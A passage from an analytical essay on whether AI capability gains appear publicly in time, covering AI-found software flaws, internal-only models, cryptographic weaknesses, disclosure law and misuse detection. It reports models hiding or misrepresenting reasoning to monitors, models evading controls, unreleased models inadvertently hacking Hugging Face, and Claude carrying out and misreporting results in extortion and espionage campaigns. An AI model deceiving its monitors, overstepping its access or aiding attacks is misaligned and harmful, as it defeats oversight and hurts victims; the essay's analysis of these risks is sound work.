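The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. By then, Claude models had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

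That is more than ten times as many, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the model. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing's credits steeply increased spending on the search at the same time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Public benchmarks could not settle the question, because the best models already scored near the top on those that test finding flaws in source code.

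Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tried cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it gains if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models a single function, a block of code that does one job, from the operating system FreeBSD. The function contained a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. He told the models what the function did and which information came from the network, then asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

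A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, even though the prompt pointed them towards the relevant kind of arithmetic. Fort says the experiment doesn't show that small models could find and exploit such flaws unaided.

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a test that gave models less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. It concluded that none of them found the flaws without extremely revealing hints, though the detailed results were more favorable. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three leading commercial models identified the problem in all 24 attempts. When given the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only two of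 24. Opus 4.6 reported that function in seven of its eight whole-file attempts, but only after reporting a different flaw.

Even when given just the single relevant function, the three commercial models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw only once in 24 attempts. The two companies' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Older models could recognise a fairly ordinary flaw when shown where to look, but they struggled with a subtle one even with that help.

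### Why searching a codebase is harder

A model that receives one suspicious function has very little left to search, because someone has already ruled out the rest of the program and the question suggests that something is wrong. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw after about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so an experiment that starts from the right function reproduces only that run and not the wider search.

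The other difficulty is false positives. After Fort published his results, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right in all six of its runs.

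A high rate of false alarms does little harm when there is one function to check. In a large program, it can make the results useless. Let p be the share of functions that contain a flaw, d the chance that the model flags a faulty function, and f the chance that it flags a sound one. Then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 10 functions in 10,000 contain a flaw, and the model flags all of them along with two thirds of the sound functions, a reviewer would face 6,670 alarms, of which 10 are real. The true false-alarm rate is probably much lower, because a repaired function closely resembles a faulty one and so is unusually easy to misjudge. But even at 1%, the reviewer would get about 100 false alarms along with the 10 real ones.

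A scaffold can filter out many false positives. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model first writes a short security briefing on the file, then looks for flaws, and then challenges each finding over several rounds while searching the rest of the code for evidence. It cannot run the program or plan its own search.

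Fort tested the scanner on the whole FreeBSD file, again with six models and three runs each. The models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired version. One small model had raised a false alarm every time it was given the repaired function by itself, but never did so inside the scanner. Its weights were the same, so the improvement came from elicitation. The comparison slightly favors the scanner because it counts only false reports of that one flaw, not of others in the file. Fort had also written the prompts for the kind of memory error involved, which may explain why small models did better here than large ones did in Semgrep's test.

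He then ran the scanner over the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which contains about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the filter. AISLE used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared to fix it, and the security team began to investigate another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Model calls cost less than $100 in total for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs.

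Cheap, public models could therefore find real flaws in a heavily studied program without anyone pointing to them. But the $100 does not include the reviewers' time, and Fort does not say how many of the findings they examined were false. He also expected the scanner to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE had found with its full system.

In finding flaws, Mythos Preview seems to have had its clearest advantage at this filtering stage. Epoch AI notes that a model that can build a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, reported few false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, said much the same, although four of Mythos Preview's five findings there were wrong and the other was a minor vulnerability. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, which could explain why so little remained.

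### Which gains the optimist's reply covers

Much of the ability to find flaws was already available through elicitation. AISLE had been running its system since mid-2025, with models from several companies, and had published its results, so the gain was partly public and defenders were already using it. Others sometimes found a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck had earlier described a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker might find it too.

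The gain in building exploits looks different. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call it a "step-change" and one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic had kept its simple scaffold and changed the model. The optimist's reply does not address a gain that is already complete before a model is released. In this case, the public depended on Anthropic to test the model beforehand and then choose to restrict its release.

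Other developers may find it hard to see such a gain coming. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these skills, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A competitor that wants only a better programming assistant could end up with a model that has the same skills, and might not notice unless it tests for them.

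The line between the two kinds of gain is still not entirely clear. Fort asked small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible outlines, but he did not have them build anything. A fairer test of the jump would give Opus 4.6 the best available scaffold and a very large token budget, then measure how many of the 181 Firefox successes it could match. If it matched most of them, the gain would look more like an overhang that Anthropic's simple scaffold had not revealed.

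### How quickly maintainers fixed the flaws

Restricting the model gave defenders time to repair flaws, and the value of that time depends on how many they could repair. Companies do not usually publish full records of the flaws they find in their own code, but Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's first figures for reports and patches in May.

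| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. Maintainers had received some of the reports only recently, so more patches will follow. But a patch protects people only once they install it, and the dashboard does not track installations. The figures also cover older Claude models and go back to November 2025, so they measure how well open-source projects cope with AI-found flaws in general.

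VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less favourable count, listing only 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Poireault's summary of the analysis in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference between 217 and 629 to two separate counts. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

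The larger number is the better measure of whether the software is safer. It also weakens VulnCheck's most damaging finding, that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Garrity reported in September that the dashboard's total was 421 patched flaws, so by the broader count maintainers had patched 208 more by November. That is still few compared with the nearly 12,000 possible flaws that Anthropic added in the same period.

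Most of the delay comes from human work. Of the 37,966 possible flaws, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to judge how serious each flaw is and write a patch. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

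Anthropic has since moved some of the checking to the maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a free scanner for projects that request it. About 63% of the reports on the November dashboard went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. The maintainers of curl received 45 reports. Of the 34 they had published by early November, they rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Such reports take up time that the maintainers could have spent on patches. Claude's severity ratings also don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

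Organisations that repair their own code moved faster. In the first three weeks after a separate Anthropic product launched, business customers used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not have to persuade an outside volunteer that each flaw was real or wait for the volunteer to have time.

The head start was short for open-source software. Anthropic announced Glasswing 63 days before it released Fable 5, while the software industry customarily allows 90 days to fix a single flaw before publishing it. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 critical or high-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave an average repair time of two weeks for such flaws, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only completed repairs. Fable 5's safeguards, if they hold, give maintainers more time, as does the lead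 of several months that the best closed models have over open-weight ones.

### Nearly twice as many recorded flaws

VulnCheck doubts that the flaws Anthropic finds are of much use to attackers. By November 9, it had identified 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. But a successful disclosure program would also produce a low figure, because it is meant to tell maintainers about flaws before attackers learn of them. The figure also leaves out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet made public.

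The catalogue as a whole is growing fast. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in 2026 by the same date, compared with roughly 48,000 in all of 2025, a record at the time. Anthropic's entries made up about 0.5% of the 2026 count.

If attackers keep exploiting the same share of a catalogue that has nearly doubled, the number of flaws they exploit also nearly doubles. At 1%, a share chosen only for illustration, that would be about 480 exploited flaws in 2025 and about 930 by November 9, 2026. Security teams would have almost twice as many flaws to deal with urgently, and almost twice as many entries to search to find them. Early counts of exploited flaws tend to be too low, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and defenders often discover attacks long after they began.

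## Discoveries made inside AI companies before the public could see them

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and OpenAI developed o1-preview in private. Both cases count against the optimist's first premise, that gains appear in public at least as soon as they appear in private. How much they count depends on what outsiders lacked. If a company builds a better scaffold around a model its customers can also use, an outsider could in principle build the same scaffold, but nobody outside can find out what a stronger, unreleased model does.

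### AlphaEvolve's year inside Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, published on May 14, 2025, introduced a scaffold that uses the company's Gemini models to design algorithms. A user supplies a rough program and an evaluator, which is software that runs a program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini to change some of the better programs found so far, then scores the new versions and stores them for use in later rounds. A later paper on using the system for mathematics, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), compares this loop to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator's scores determining which programs survive.

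By the time of the announcement, Google had spent more than a year using a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Given how long the rule had been in use, AlphaEvolve must have been working by the spring of 2024, which fits VentureBeat's report that Google had used it internally for over a year.

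Before outsiders knew that AlphaEvolve existed, this scaffold around Gemini had already made Gemini slightly cheaper to train. It sped up one of the main operations in training by 23%, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best result since 1969. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics as well. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, or roughly ten problems.

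Outsiders had some warning, because Google DeepMind had published a simpler system, FunSearch, in 2023. It improved single functions instead of whole programs. After the company described AlphaEvolve, others quickly built several open-source versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), was published five months after the announcement and equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google's own customers waited longer for access. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview on December 9, at least 18 months after Google began using the scheduling rule.

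So other people could probably have built something similar in 2024 if they had thought of it, although Google DeepMind does not say which versions of Gemini it used that year, and some of the early results may have come from models not yet available to customers. In the hypothetical case with a private user, a 60-day head start was enough for the first serious harm to come before the countermeasure, and Google's head start was at least six times as long.

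AlphaEvolve's improvement to job scheduling is harmless, but the tool works on any problem where software can score the answer, which includes building exploits. Google had scientific and commercial reasons to announce it eventually, while a state hacking unit would have no reason to disclose a similar tool.

### An algorithm published ten days after its discovery

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods shrink the exponent to a fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is a limit to this shrinking. For some fixed δ greater than zero, every method needs, on the hardest problems, a time of at least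 about

2^(δn)

An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, 2026. The exponent in the algorithm's running time eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic published the result on October 26, and OpenAI announced its own refutation the same day, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

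Both companies disclosed the mathematics, so outsiders could examine it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 10^10000 variables. No computer could store a problem of either size. Outsiders could not, however, test the Claude model that had made the discovery.

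Ten days is a short delay, and it was easy for Anthropic to be open because the algorithm had no practical use. Code-breaking problems can be rewritten as 3-SAT problems, so an algorithm that worked on problems of ordinary size might have threatened much of the world's encryption. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to publish it, and outsiders would not have known about the decision.

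### Weaknesses in cryptography, reported in confidence

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the algorithms.

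Governments and companies have spent years moving to replacements known as post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies said these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

The public learned about AI's ability to attack cryptography in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes improved attacks on two algorithms, found with Mythos Preview |
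| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards |
| December 2 | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use |
| December 3 | A British agency confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the discoveries were theirs |

The early sign in the first row came from a model Anthropic had restricted, not from public use, and Anthropic chose to publish it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. An optimist could point to these results, which are just the sort of weak early version the argument predicts and came 127 days before the US agencies'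 announcement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have become good at this at a better time, because the move to new algorithms was already under way.

The US government heard about the later weaknesses first. The companies say they reported them promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Some companies also heard early. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on December 2 that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal". According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), he advised people to assume that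 anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most secure web traffic, could be at risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms or disclosed their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew before it warned the public.

Officials gave mixed messages about the threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to newer standards, but told the public in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that a separate NSA notice called the discoveries a significant threat, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile that notice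 with the joint statement. Both descriptions can be true if an attack is possible in principle but hard to carry out. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, leaned toward this explanation, saying he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which he placed in "the domain of national security".

Secrecy also led some readers to the wrong conclusion. On December 2, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on the mathematics of the newer standards. The guess was reasonable, but the companies later said the warning and the papers were unrelated. Someone who made the same guess might have delayed switching to the new standards, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Whitehouse corrected the mistake a day later.

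### If the strongest models stay inside

Customers could not have warned of these weaknesses because they did not have the models. That may become normal. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. She based this on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, but their number does not show what share of the staff agrees with them.

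The sources told Mills that the models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people and software monitoring them. There is a debate about whether to keep future models of this strength for internal use only, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

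An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its own use of its models. Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, the spokesperson said, and had delayed the main training run of one recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that staff have these doubts.

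Using a dangerous model only inside the company would keep it away from ordinary criminals, but it would also exclude most of the people who might notice a new capability, including customers who try strange prompts and independent researchers who publish what they find. The company's engineers would keep improving their scaffolds and running the model on large token budgets, since they would use it for their own work every day. Capabilities would keep improving, but the public would see only older models and might think they were the best there are.

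Those hidden gains could reach the public all at once if the company changed its mind about release, a competitor released an equally strong model, or someone stole the weights. The improvements would already have been made, but only the company's staff would know about them. This differs from Christiano's worry, which was about easy improvements that pile up because nobody has made them.

Some information would still get out, because companies like to show what their models can do. Mills mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician found with an unreleased version of Claude. Anyone who read about it in November could guess that the same model might be good at attacking cryptography, which is also mathematics. But nobody could tell from a proof whether a model deceives its monitors, and the company decides which results to publish.

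Outsiders can also learn about an unreleased model's capabilities because something goes wrong. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. If serious harm is the first public sign of a dangerous capability, the timing condition leaves no time for a response.

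### Telling the authorities first

Optimists have a good answer to much of this. They argue that private discovery followed by a confidential report is a better warning system than the public discovery the original argument relies on. When someone discovers a dangerous capability in public, attackers learn of it on the same day as defenders. A developer who discovers it first and reports it to the authorities can inform defenders before attackers find out. Developers also search for these capabilities deliberately, with better models and larger budgets than the public has.

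The cryptography case supports this. A government with the power to act heard about the weaknesses before the public did, and the companies restricted access to the findings. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a customer had found the same weaknesses and posted them on a forum, anyone with the necessary skill could have started using them immediately.

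A company's head start lasts only until somebody hostile makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and announced it on the same day. They also independently found weaknesses in cryptography, but have not said whether they found the same ones. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Defenders need a long time to move their systems to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, with critical systems done sooner. Otto reports that Google has set a deadline of 2029. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

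Suppose, for illustration, that k other groups are each capable of the discovery and each has an independent chance q of making it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them has made it after T years is

1 − (1 − q)^(kT)

If four such groups each have a 20% chance a year of repeating the discovery, the chance that at least one has done so is about 41% after seven months, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have finished, and about 97% after four years, when the federal deadline falls. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very low for a secret to be likely to last until 2030. Open-weight models trail the best released models by only several months, so a group might soon not need its own frontier model to repeat the work.

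For some information, the warning has already come too late. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now in the hope of reading them later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Switching to new algorithms in 2027 protects messages sent after the switch, but not a message that somebody recorded in 2025.

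Confidential warnings are also hard to check for anyone who wasn't briefed. Cryptography Engineering (2026), writing about Anthropic's July results, pointed out that an attack that recovers keys within hours is very easy to verify, because the researchers can hand over the code. A subtle speedup needs experts to confirm that the proof covers the right claim. For the December findings, a company that runs old equipment has neither the code nor experts' confirmation of a proof, so it has to decide how much to spend based on the word of two AI developers and the agencies they briefed. The NCSC's confirmation helps, since the agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but a bank or a hospital still doesn't know which of its systems are affected.

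The warnings described so far also depend on the developer deciding to speak. Anthropic and OpenAI did, and OpenAI has also warned the public about a model before its general release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first.

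But a flaw in decades-old mathematics is easy for an AI company to report, because the flaw is not the company's fault and finding it makes the company's models look impressive. Reporting that its own model has been deceiving the people who monitor it would be much more painful, especially for a company selling shares to the public. The good conduct in December is therefore only weak evidence of what a company would do with a discovery that embarrassed it.

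### What the law requires companies to report

The law could require what companies are unwilling to do voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly covering internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

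The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to play one of a few specified roles, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A mathematical weakness that a model found in a test and a person might later exploit does not clearly fit this definition. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so their warnings can reach officials but not the public.

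SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This sounds close to what Mills's sources described, but they were partly describing internal tests, and the law excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, so a company might not have to report it to the state.

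A developer must not punish employees who report a substantial danger of this kind to the authorities, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report it internally. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, so an engineer who sees something alarming while using the model for other work may not qualify.

The EU's AI Act does less about models that companies keep internal. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company places a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Testing of that kind revealed the cryptographic weaknesses. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model used for purely internal processes falls outside the rules if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers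 could dispute whether a model that writes most of a company's commercial code is essential to its products.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. Officials could learn from this that a very large model is coming, but not what it can do. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the full report is due only when they put the model on the market. If they never do, they might never have to send one.

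Neither law would clearly have obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to tell the US government what they had found. One American proposal comes closer. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the executive order that brought forward the federal deadline also directs officials to propose stronger rules for contractors on disclosing cryptographic weaknesses. These rules would bind only companies that do business with the federal government, and they would cover a discovery like the one in December only if they applied to weaknesses in widely used algorithms as well as faults in a contractor's own products.

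## Misuse on company services: how long detection and response took

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers handles every customer's requests, so it can notice misuse without waiting for a report. Roger relied on this when he argued that the company would probably catch anyone trying to get more out of a model than professional testers had. Since 2025, AI companies have published enough cases to check how soon they catch people and how much damage those people do first.

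### What a provider can see and do

The provider of a closed model can read what customers send and what the model replies. When a customer uses an agent, the provider also receives the commands the model issues and their results, which may include files from a victim's computer. It knows which account made each request, how fast requests arrive and how much the customer spends. In one hacking campaign, Claude performed several operations a second for long periods, so Anthropic could tell that software was running the attack rather than a person typing.

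Staff could not read every conversation, so providers rely on classifiers, AI systems that score conversations for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Investigators then look into suspicious accounts. Anthropic also uses probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs.

A provider that finds misuse can ban the account, tighten its filters, restrict who may use a model or weaken the service for particular requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 openly passes some requests about hacking and biology to a less powerful model. Under a separate restriction, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, users got worse answers without being told. Critics objected that customers should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. The most drastic option is to withdraw a model from everyone, including honest customers. Anthropic took much less drastic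 steps in the cases below.

A provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own model, so it misses what the attacker does elsewhere or asks another company's model. It also has to guess at the purpose of a request, because hired security testers do much of the same work as criminals. The person using an account may not be the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, a secret code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

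### Two hacking campaigns in 2025

In late August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for vulnerable networks, helped the criminal break in and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes asked for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Anthropic called the case "unprecedented".

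The criminal used a scaffold that Anthropic already sold to the public, adding a file of instructions for it to follow, and did not need to build an elaborate new one. Anthropic wrote that this setup could give a single person the impact of a whole criminal team.

Anthropic banned the accounts and gave technical details to partners who might face similar attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to June. In late August, at least eight weeks later, Anthropic reported only that it had started building a classifier for this kind of activity. The dates are a little uncertain, because the August report places the 17 victims in "just the last month", which fits a June discovery only if Anthropic wrote that passage well before publishing it.

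In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a much more automated campaign. A group that it believes worked for the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes checking the result and approving the attack.

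Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

The group mostly used standard open-source hacking tools, but it built a scaffold that connected them to Claude Code and kept track of each attack over several days. Clymer's re-testing cannot cover a state hacking unit like this one, whose scaffold is unpublished. The public learned of the gain in capability only because the provider was monitoring use of its service.

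Roger's prediction was half right. Anthropic caught the group because its attack went on long enough to set off the company's detection systems, but by then the group had already launched its campaign. Anthropic spent another ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and told the public in November.

### Whether the warnings came in time

After Anthropic discovered the extortion case, defenders had 11 to 15 weeks to prepare for something worse before it detected the espionage campaign, depending on when in June the discovery came. The attackers in the extortion case directed Claude closely, while those in the espionage campaign mostly approved its plans. About three weeks before it detected the espionage campaign, Anthropic had still not reported a finished countermeasure to the extortion case, and whatever it had in place did not keep the espionage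 group out of its victims' networks.

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers again and started building systems to spot automated attacks earlier. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that by then the espionage group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone could download attack frameworks that reproduced much of the group's scaffold.

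The harm was also greater. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. One breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a provider that noticed it the next morning would have been too late to stop the theft.

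Countermeasures may also stop working sooner than they used to. In a Russian espionage operation, AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rebuilt it whenever it was detected. The timing condition assumes that a countermeasure keeps working once it is in place, which may not be true against these attackers.

Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards that may well draw on the lessons of 2025. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three of the nine months that the report covers, and Anthropic could count only the hacking it detected. The early cases also did not prevent more serious attacks with Anthropic's other models.

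### Influence campaigns and the Binance theft

A provider sees much less of an operation when most of it happens away from the model. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

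OpenAI could see someone drafting a document, but the deception came later, when the operators passed it off as a leak. A ban ends the operators' access to ChatGPT but doesn't remove the front organisation or the published articles. The bans also came after the claims had spread. AI may not have been the most effective part of these campaigns, since the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

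Hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 used one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of the AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

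If Segal is right, the new danger came from the victim's decision to use an AI tool that an attacker could take over. The theft did not depend on any model becoming more capable after release, and testing the underlying model's hacking skills would not have revealed the danger, however good the elicitation. If the tool ran on an outside provider's model, that provider would have seen requests from Binance's own account, as it would with a stolen key.

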